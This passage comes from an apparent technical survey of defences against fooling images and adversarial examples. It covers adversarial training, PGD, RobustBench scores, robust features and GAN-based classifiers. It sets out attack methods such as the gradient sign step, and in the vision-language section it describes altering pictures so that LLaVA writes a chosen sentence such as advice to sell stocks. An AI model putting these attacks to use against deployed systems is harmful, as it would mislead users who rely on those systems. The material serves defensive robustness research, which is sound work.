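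The frozen layers had been trained to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart, and that training did not reward detecting that a picture contained no object. A network trained with fooling images from the start can develop features for this. AlexNet probably did so in 2014, since it recognised many PicBreeder pictures as CPPN-generated.

The 2025 study therefore shows that a low-compute version of the defence, which doesn't train the earlier layers on fooling images, fails on three quite different networks. Gupta, Adami and Dolson conclude more broadly that this kind of retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but their experiment can't support that conclusion because they never tested a network whose earlier layers had also learned from fooling images.

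The 2014 ImageNet result shows that training a whole network can make one search fail when it runs for the same number of generations as before, but Nguyen and colleagues retrained that network only once. The training took about ten days on a single graphics processor, which may be why they stopped there. Their digit experiment, in which they trained every layer and the search still found fooling images, is in some ways more informative. It proves that such images exist, whereas a search may find none simply because it is a poor search.

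Neither study ran a direct test, which would involve training all the layers of ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 with fooling images and running the one-pixel search before and after training, with the same number of queries each time.

### Whether repeated rounds converge

Each round of retraining might remove some of the remaining fooling images until none are left. *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets* (Jin, Lazarow and Tu, 2017) gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. Its method is meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images, but the training loop is very similar to retraining on fooling images. The classifier starts from noise and changes it until it classifies the result as a real example. That result is added to the training data as a false example, and the classifier trains again.

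In their formulation, the false images made in round $t$ come from the distribution

$$p_t(x) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\frac{q_t(\text{real}\mid x)}{q_t(\text{false}\mid x)}\;p_0(x)$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of plain noise, $q_t$ is the current classifier's probability, and $Z_t$ is a constant that makes the total 1. If the classifier gives an image odds of 99 to 1 of being real, that image gets 99 times the weight it would have at even odds. Jin and colleagues compare this distribution with that of the real images, $p^+$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions match:

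$$KL(p^+\,\|\,p_{t+1}) \le KL(p^+\,\|\,p_t)$$

So the false images never move further from the real ones, and Jin and colleagues derive that they eventually converge on the real images. Anything the classifier accepts would then look like a real example.

The derivation assumes that each new classifier improves on the last, which is the point in question. In the digit experiment, the fifteenth network was about as easy to fool as the second.

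Fooling images could remain even if $p_t$ matched the real distribution almost perfectly, because the divergence is an average. If 99% of the images in $p_t$ follow the real distribution exactly and the other 1% are meaningless patterns, the divergence is only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. An attacker needs just one of those patterns and can search for it directly.

Jin and colleagues warn that late in training, the false images look so much like real ones that labelling them false may make the classifier worse. They suggest stopping when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves.

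*AdvFoolGen* (2020) describes a generator whose pictures keep fooling a network even after the network has trained on earlier ones. Accuracy on the original images began to fall as the number of these pictures in the training set grew. The pictures mix features of three classes, including the class of the image they started from, so even people would disagree about how to label them. Nguyen and colleagues probably avoided this drop in accuracy because their pictures looked so little like real examples.

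The most intensive attempt at repeated retraining used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) made single images that each scored highly for dozens of unrelated captions. To defend the model, they trained it further on ImageNet, adding a fresh noise image and the current fooling image to every batch of 20 photographs. Both added images had a special label for images unlike anything natural.

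After every training step, the search updated the fooling image to suit the changed model. One pass through ImageNet at this batch size takes about 64,000 steps, so the image was updated about 64,000 times. Afterwards, the original fooling image and the noise both scored well below real photographs. But when Freiberger and colleagues started a new search from scratch, it found an image that scored about as well as real photographs.

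They mention no frozen layers, so the explanation for the 2025 result probably doesn't apply here. But their training was limited in other ways. The learning rate was only one ten-millionth, and the model saw one fooling image at a time, each a slight modification of the one before. It may have learned to reject little beyond that one series of images. Nguyen and colleagues added thousands of images from hundreds of separate runs, so their model saw a wider variety.

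None of these experiments found convergence. The evidence against convergence is strongest for small networks that classify digits, where every layer was trained and 15 networks in a row were easy to fool. The question remains open for large photograph classifiers, because nobody in these studies trained all the layers through several rounds with varied new fooling images.

### Defences outside the classifier

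Combining several networks did not eliminate fooling images, although many of these images work on only one network. AlexNet gave the same label to only 20.7% of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. But when they evolved images against the averaged output of three different networks, they still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

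Another option is to put a separate detector in front of the model. Freiberger and colleagues trained one on 60,000 images, half ordinary photographs and half the same kind of photographs altered to fool CLIP. It distinguished the two kinds in new images with 99.01% accuracy. However, all the test images came from the same method as the training images, and nobody searched for an image that would fool both the detector and CLIP.

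Disturbing the picture may also help. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the one-pixel search to CLIP and to DINOv3, a model that represents pictures as lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. They started from a white canvas and changed under 1% of the colour values on average. For 94.1% of ImageNet classes on CLIP and 85.8% on DINOv3, the resulting nearly blank image matched the intended class better than any of the 999 others. Neither test used softmax confidence, so softmax can't be the only cause of the problem.

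These images were fragile. In a test on 64 of the CLIP images, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping to the central 90% of the picture cut it to 4.7%. But Gupta and colleagues applied these changes only after the search had finished. An attacker who knew about the compression could apply it to every candidate during the search and keep only the changes that still worked after compression. Evolved images had already passed a similar test in 2014, when Nguyen and colleagues scored each ImageNet picture by AlexNet's average confidence over ten crops, some of them mirrored. The CPPN pictures still reached a median of 88.11%.

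## Adversarial training on altered images that keep their true labels

Developers who train on fooling images have to add a new class for them. In adversarial training, the images keep their original labels, but the developer alters them throughout training to raise the network's error. This makes networks much harder to fool with small changes, but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

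### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too much like linear functions. Researchers had first suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker can change each of $n$ pixels by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation limit. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the score rises by

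$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

A digit image has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. If the average weight is 0.05 and each pixel can change by at most 0.25, one pixel moves the score by only about 0.0125, but all 784 together move it by 9.8. In a classifier with two classes, a shift of 9.8 towards the wrong class divides the odds of the right class by about 18,000. The classifier's confidence in a correct answer would drop from 99.9% to about 5%.

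Larger pictures give the attacker even more numbers to change. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains 150,528. Even if the weights were a tenth as large, changing each number by 4/255, which is hard to see, would shift the score by 11.8.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with a limit of 0.25, which people could still read.

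The linear explanation also accounts for how adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Their effect depends on the direction of the change, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that fools one network often fools others. When a deep digit network and a simple linear one both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the same reason, averaging many networks gives little protection. A group of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of the digits altered to fool the whole group.

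### The gradient sign step

A deep network isn't linear, but over a short distance a linear function approximates it fairly well. If $J$ is the loss and $g_i$ is the rate at which it rises with pixel $i$, a small change $\eta$ gives

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i \eta_i g_i$$

Each $\eta_i$ must lie between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. The term $\eta_i g_i$ is therefore largest when $\eta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. Doing this for every pixel gives the fast gradient sign method:

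$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label and $\nabla_x J$ is the list of all the $g_i$. Backpropagation, which training already uses to find how the loss depends on the weights, also gives the slopes for all the pixels in one pass. Earlier attacks needed a slow optimisation for every image, so training on many altered images was impractical.

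With a limit of 0.25, this single step made a deep digit network misread 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A limit of 0.1 caused an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10, but the researchers had rescaled those images, so the two limits aren't directly comparable. On ImageNet, they changed a network's classification of one photograph by altering each pixel value by only 0.007, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

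### Training on altered digits

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits. Their loss was

$$\tilde{J} = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, so that both versions counted equally. Suppose the network gives the correct digit a probability of 90% on the ordinary image and 10% on the altered one. The two losses are 0.11 and 2.30, and the mixed loss is 1.20. Almost all of it comes from the altered image, so that is where training has most to gain. The program makes new altered images as it goes, so they always suit the current network.

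This training lowered the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network trained the same way, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% on ordinary digits over five runs. Without adversarial training, the larger network had an error rate of 1.14%, so size alone did not produce the gain.

When the trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. A system that rejected only low-confidence answers would therefore have accepted many of these mistakes.

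Training with random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. A network trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misread 86.2% of the adversarial digits. With noise drawn evenly from the range between −0.25 and +0.25, it misread 90.4%. Under the linear argument, noise gives little protection because random changes mostly cancel out. In the example with 784 pixels and an average weight of 0.05, they typically shift the score by about 0.35, compared with 9.8 for an adversarial change. A network trained on noise therefore almost never sees images changed in the direction an attacker would choose.

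These results are promising, but the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and an attacker can take more than one step.

### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by stating exactly what a robust classifier should achieve. Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss. They looked for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

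$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of allowed changes, here those that change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The inner part of the formula is the attack, which searches $S$ for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower that maximum. If the maximum for an image is low enough, no change in $S$ can make the network misclassify it, whatever method the attacker uses.

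Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The program starts at a random point within the allowed range around the image and takes a small gradient sign step. It moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to the limit, then recalculates the gradient at the new point and repeats. The network then trains on the final image with its original label. For CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues set the limit at 8 and used seven steps of size 2.

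The extra steps matter a great deal. Networks trained on one-step examples with large limits learned to handle the narrow set of changes that the one-step method produces, but had no resistance to PGD.

PGD could still miss a change that raises the loss much more. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other attacks that follow the gradient won't do much better, but it can't exclude rare, isolated changes that following the gradient wouldn't find.

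Danskin's theorem, a classical result, guarantees that training on the worst image found will lower the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the search finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, but in practice the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

On CIFAR-10, their network classified 87.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. It was 64.2% when the attacker had no access to the network and made the altered images on a separately trained copy. On digits with a limit of 0.3, accuracy was much higher, at 98.8% on ordinary images and 89.3% against the strongest attack they tried.

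Network size also mattered. A simple boundary may separate images of cats from images of dogs, but a robust boundary must also lie some distance from every image, which requires a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks to classify digits against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image.

### The best results by late 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tracks progress in robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a fixed limit. The standard attack is AutoAttack, which combines four methods. The usual limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

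A fixed attack such as AutoAttack can make a defence look stronger than it is, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. For example, MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to an already trained network, raised the leading CIFAR-10 network's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack adapted to the new operation reduced the modified network's score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score under AutoAttack.

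The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) later reported 74.97% with a transformer, which appears to be the highest figure for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% with a very large transformer, 11.4 percentage points above the previous record.

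| Images and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

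*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports a figure for ImageNet that is half a percentage point higher, 71.54%, but that difference is too small to show which method is better.

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, has come from more data and computing power. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million more from image generators. They estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The whole run took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

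Wu and colleagues trained their classifier for the equivalent of 10,000 passes through CIFAR-10. At the speed they report, that would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. To save computing power on ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues did most of the training on images 84 pixels across and used full-sized ones at the end.

Computing power buys less robustness than it buys ordinary accuracy, according to Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. Bartoldson and colleagues came to a similar conclusion after training many networks of different sizes. With ideal training data, their formula for the loss is

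$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but $E$ remains however much a developer spends. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024.

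That estimate extends the curve to a billion times the computing power of their largest run and assumes that training methods stay the same, so I would treat the number of years as rough. But even if the estimate is far off, adding computing power alone still looks like a poor way to close the gap.

### When the altered image no longer fits its label

Adversarial training depends on the original label staying correct after an image is altered. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this by showing people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. From the answers, they estimated that about 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels. For example, people disagreed about what an altered image of a horse showed.

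By this estimate, people would also score only about 90% on the test. A perfect score would be a bad sign, because the network would have to label some pictures as horses when people no longer recognised them as horses. The study was small, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that the best networks are about 15 percentage points below human performance rather than 25.

The problem gets worse as the limit increases. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half of the full range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. No classifier could recover the label from that. The developer must therefore choose a limit small enough to keep the labels true, but an attacker can exceed it.

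### Changes outside the training limit

Protection can end abruptly just beyond the limit used in training. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a limit of 0.3 held up well at 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that.

The limits so far are $\ell_\infty$ limits, which cap the change to each pixel. An $\ell_2$ limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of their sizes. Both let the attacker change a few pixels a lot if the others stay nearly the same. The ImageNet network from Wang, Li and colleagues scored 71.0% under its $\ell_\infty$ attack, 70.4% under an $\ell_2$ attack and 46.7% under an $\ell_1$ attack. These attacks differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show precisely how much protection carried over. Still, the network beat the previous $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ records by more than 12 percentage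 points, so training at a larger scale helped with both.

The network's design also affects robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first stage of a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. This and some changes to the training improved robustness to the $\ell_\infty$ attack and to kinds of image alteration that the network hadn't trained on.

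In 2019 Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks pointed out that adversarial training can make a classifier worse at recognising pictures with some natural changes, such as fog or low contrast. Fog changes a whole picture smoothly and by much more than 8/255, so there was little reason to expect adversarial training to protect against it. A developer mainly worried about bad weather should include pictures of it in the training data.

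### Vision-language encoders

Chatbots that accept pictures often contain an image encoder such as CLIP, which matches pictures to captions. An attacker who can alter the picture may be able to control what the chatbot writes. Two earlier defences, TeCoA and FARE, briefly trained a finished CLIP encoder on adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial images throughout the training of a new encoder, ΔCLIP.

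Their attack changed each picture so that the encoder would match it with the wrong caption, and the training taught the encoder to match it with the correct one. To save computing power, they began with about 5 billion small pictures and two-step attacks, then moved to larger pictures and up to four steps. The training took about a week on a TPU v4-512, another large cluster of Google's chips.

ΔCLIP classified 74.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and 60.0% after an attack with a limit of 4/255. OpenAI's original CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. Adversarial training probably lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by more than this gap of less than two percentage points, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network and was trained on different data with richer captions. ΔCLIP's accuracy under attack varied widely by subject, with 88.0% on car models but only 5.0% on satellite images. Even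 without an attack, its accuracy on satellite images was 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for the original.

The researchers then connected the encoders to LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. They altered photographs to make it produce a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. With a limit of 4/255, the attack always worked on the version with ordinary CLIP and never on the versions with robust encoders. At 16/255, it worked 65.0% of the time with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA. The best version used ΔCLIP and further adversarial training of the combined model with a limit of 8/255. The attack succeeded against it in only two of 60 attempts (3.3%).

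So some protection extended to twice the largest limit used in training. But the test counted an attack as a failure whenever the model didn't produce the chosen sentence, even if its caption was wrong. For one target sentence, the attack never produced the sentence, but the quality score of the best version's captions still fell from 113.9 at 4/255 to 42.1 at 16/255. An attacker who only wanted to make the captions worse would have been quite successful.

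### Fragile features that predict the label

The linear argument explains how small changes can add up, but not why networks rely on such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the patterns do predict the label.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

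$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this is still true after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose the average of $y f(x)$ is 0.1 for some faint texture, and an attacker can lower it by 0.2. The texture is useful on ordinary images, but the attack changes its average to −0.1, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, including fragile ones that people don't notice.

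One of their experiments used deliberately wrong labels. They altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, nearly every label was wrong. In one version, they changed every cat slightly towards "deer" and labelled it "deer", changed every dog towards "frog" and labelled it "frog", and so on for all ten classes.

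A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from the visible shapes, it would have called the cats deer. It must have learned to recognise deer from the faint changes, and those same patterns must also occur in real photographs of deer. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random instead, the accuracy was 63.3%.

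In another experiment, they used a robust network to make new versions of the training images that kept mainly the features that network relied on. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these images had some resistance to attack, even though it had never trained on an adversarial example. This supports the idea that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the network.

The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. In one, Gabriel Goh showed that in the random version of the relabelling experiment, a small change towards "deer" also shifts the robust features slightly towards "deer", and a network can learn something from that shift. This weakens the 63.3% result but doesn't explain the 43.7%, because in the non-random version the robust features of the original picture consistently point to the wrong answer.

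Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others. A new network trained on them with the wrong labels learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Nakkiran also described a simple task with no fragile features to learn, in which a network that overfitted to noisy data was still easy to attack. So some adversarial examples only exploit faults in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and replied that they had claimed only that useful fragile features exist and that networks use them.

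Eric Wallace suggested that the relabelling experiment may instead be a special case of one network passing on knowledge to another through wrong labels. Wallace trained a network only on pictures that another network had misclassified, with the wrong answers as labels and no adversarial changes. The new network still classified ordinary pictures much better than chance, so a trained network's wrong labels evidently carry information about what it has learned.

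I'm convinced by the narrower claim that some of the changes that fool one network contain patterns that help another network classify real photographs. This also explains why such changes transfer so well between networks. But the experiments don't measure what share of adversarial examples contain these patterns.

If ordinary networks rely on patterns that people can't see, robust training should push a network towards visible ones. There is some evidence for this. When Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the weights of their digit networks as pictures, the weights from adversarial training were more localised and easier to interpret. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that when a robust network classified photographs, the pixels that most affected the loss tended to trace the outlines of the object, while in an ordinary network they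 looked like noise.

Attacks on robust networks also tend to look more meaningful. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their most robust models to make them write a sentence about selling stocks, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, parts of the words became visible in the image.

Even so, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that a robust network doesn't necessarily sort pictures as a person would. It examined 17 ImageNet models from RobustBench and several others.

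### The cost in ordinary accuracy

If fragile features help to predict the label, a network that stops using them should lose some accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a simple artificial task. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted slightly towards the label, say by 0.1.

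A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of 1,000 of them predicts it with 99.9% accuracy because most of the noise cancels out. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can make each weak feature slightly favor the wrong label, which reduces the same classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, since a change of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1.

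No classifier can have the best of both here. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier has an ordinary error rate of $\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ at 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The proof shows that a conflict can exist even with unlimited data and computing power, but not how large it is for photographs. The strong features in photographs may be much more than 95% accurate, since people recognise both ordinary and slightly altered photographs very well.

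*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. On average, the robust models were 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and 17.9 points less accurate on ImageNet. These gaps overstate the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also used better designs and often far more data. Compared with ordinary models of exactly the same design, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

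Even the matched figures may understate the gap for ImageNet, because Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with their original recipes, and better recipes now exist. But the average also includes many old robust models. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% ordinary accuracy, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, although newer network designs account for part of that rise.

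Developers can also adjust the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy, but putting too much weight on robustness can lower both. Wu and colleagues used a common method called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's predictions for the original and altered images differ. A constant, $\beta$, sets the penalty's weight. When they raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6 on one of their networks, ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% when $\beta$ was 3, then fell to 70.69%.

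In the 2014 digit results, adversarial training made the network better at reading ordinary digits, which seems to contradict all this. However, when Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network against a stronger attack with a slightly larger limit, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.8%. The milder training of 2014 may have mostly prevented overfitting, which was a real problem for that large network. A network trained against a stronger attack has to give up features that it could otherwise have used.

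### Using altered images to improve accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial images to improve accuracy on ImageNet, where training on them had usually reduced it. They suspected that the reduction came from batch normalisation, a standard part of many networks. A batch normalisation layer takes the numbers that the network has computed for a group of images, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Adversarial images produce numbers with a different average and spread from those of unaltered images, so when a group contains both, the layer uses a combined average and standard deviation that fit neither type.

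The AdvProp method gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for ordinary images and one for adversarial images. Both types of image share all the other weights. At each step, the program makes adversarial versions of a batch of images, runs the network on both versions using the matching normalisation layers, adds the two losses and updates the network. After training, the developer discards the normalisation layers for adversarial images and uses the network normally.

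AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, one of the best networks of the time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was larger, 7.0 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet without extra data and beat a model trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

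AdvProp uses adversarial images as extra training data, not to make networks withstand attacks. The shared weights learn from these images but can still keep some of the fragile features that help with ordinary photographs.

Separate normalisation may not be essential, though. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) got a similar benefit in a vision transformer by giving each type of image its own classification token, a short list of learned numbers that the network uses to collect information about the whole picture. The image types shared all the other weights, including those for normalisation, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose by about one percentage point. The benefit seems to depend on the network having a few separate weights for each type of image, and on the developer specifying during training which type each image is.

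## Classifiers trained against an image generator

Adversarial training makes false images by altering real ones. A generative adversarial network (GAN) instead uses a neural network, the generator, to make them from random numbers. As the classifier gets better at spotting the false images, the generator is trained to make ones that are harder to spot. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They wanted the images and used the classifier only to train the generator, but other researchers soon tried to use the same process to train better classifiers.

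### Two networks with opposite goals

One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The other, the discriminator, is a classifier with two classes, real and generated. Its output $D(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ came from the training data. The 2014 paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Both train on the same quantity, but in opposite directions:

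$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator recognises real images, and the second is high when it recognises generated ones. Suppose the discriminator assigns a 90% probability of being real to a real image and 20% to a generated one, so the terms sum to −0.33. If the generator improves until its image gets 60%, the sum falls to −1.02.

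Training alternates between the networks. The discriminator takes a step on a batch of real and generated images, which is ordinary supervised learning, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs points out. Then the generator takes a step. It never receives a real image and learns only from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the picture seem more real. The gradient is used to update the generator's weights, which affects every picture it makes afterwards, whereas an adversarial attack uses the same kind of gradient to change a single picture.

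Training the generator to lower $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ works badly at the start, when the discriminator easily rejects the generator's images. If the discriminator gives an image only a 0.1% probability of being real, a small change in its raw score barely affects $\log(1-D)$, so the generator learns almost nothing. The same change affects $\log D$ about a thousand times as much. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$, which has the same end point.

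### Why the discriminator ends at chance

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ measure how common the image is among real and generated pictures. If it is nine times as common among real ones, the best answer is 90%. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the two numbers are equal for every image and the best answer is always 50%. No amount of computing power would help, because the pictures contain no evidence of where they came from.

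Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved that the only optimum is a generator that exactly matches the distribution of real images. They also proved that training reaches this optimum if the discriminator is optimal at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely. Real training meets neither condition. In one common failure, the generator makes nearly the same picture from many random inputs. A discriminator can also end up at 50% because it is too weak to find the remaining differences, so reaching 50% doesn't prove that the generator is perfect.

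### Adding a "generated" class

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, used an ordinary classifier as the discriminator, with one output for each of the $K$ real classes and another for "generated". *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) proposed the same extra class in the same month. This class resembles the one that Nguyen and colleagues added for fooling images, but here the generated images change throughout training.

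The aim was also different. Salimans and colleagues wanted to train a classifier from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Their loss has three parts:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\log p(y\mid x, y\le K) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\log\big[1-p(K{+}1\mid x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\log p(K{+}1\mid x)$$

The first part of the loss is the usual loss on labelled images. The second rewards the classifier for putting an unlabelled real image in any of the real classes, and the third rewards it for recognising generated images. If an unlabelled digit gets 50% for "3", 40% for "8" and 10% for "generated", the second part is 0.11, whichever digit it really is. Without the generated images, the second part would teach the classifier nothing, since the classifier could reduce it to zero by always giving "generated" a probability of 0%.

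Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so Salimans and colleagues could fix the "generated" score at zero. The probability that an image is real is then

$$D(x) = \frac{Z}{Z+1}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}$$

The cat photograph with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 has a $Z$ of 11.2, so the classifier gives it a 92% probability of being real. It gives the static with scores of −4, −6 and −7 a 2% probability. Training on generated images therefore lowers their scores for all the real classes at once, much as the constant junk output did in the 1992 ZIP code reader.

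The best classifiers were trained against a generator that used feature matching. This method trains the generator to produce images whose average activations in one of the classifier's internal layers match those of real images, rather than training it to fool the discriminator directly.

### Results with few labels

The table gives error rates for single classifiers, averaged over several random choices of labelled images. SVHN is the collection of photographed house numbers.

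| Images | Labelled images | Error rate | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 20 | 16.8% | – |
| MNIST digits | 50 | 2.2% | – |
| MNIST digits | 100 | 0.93% | 0.96% |
| SVHN | 500 | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.1% | 16.6% |
| SVHN | 2,000 | 6.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 21.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 17.7% | – |

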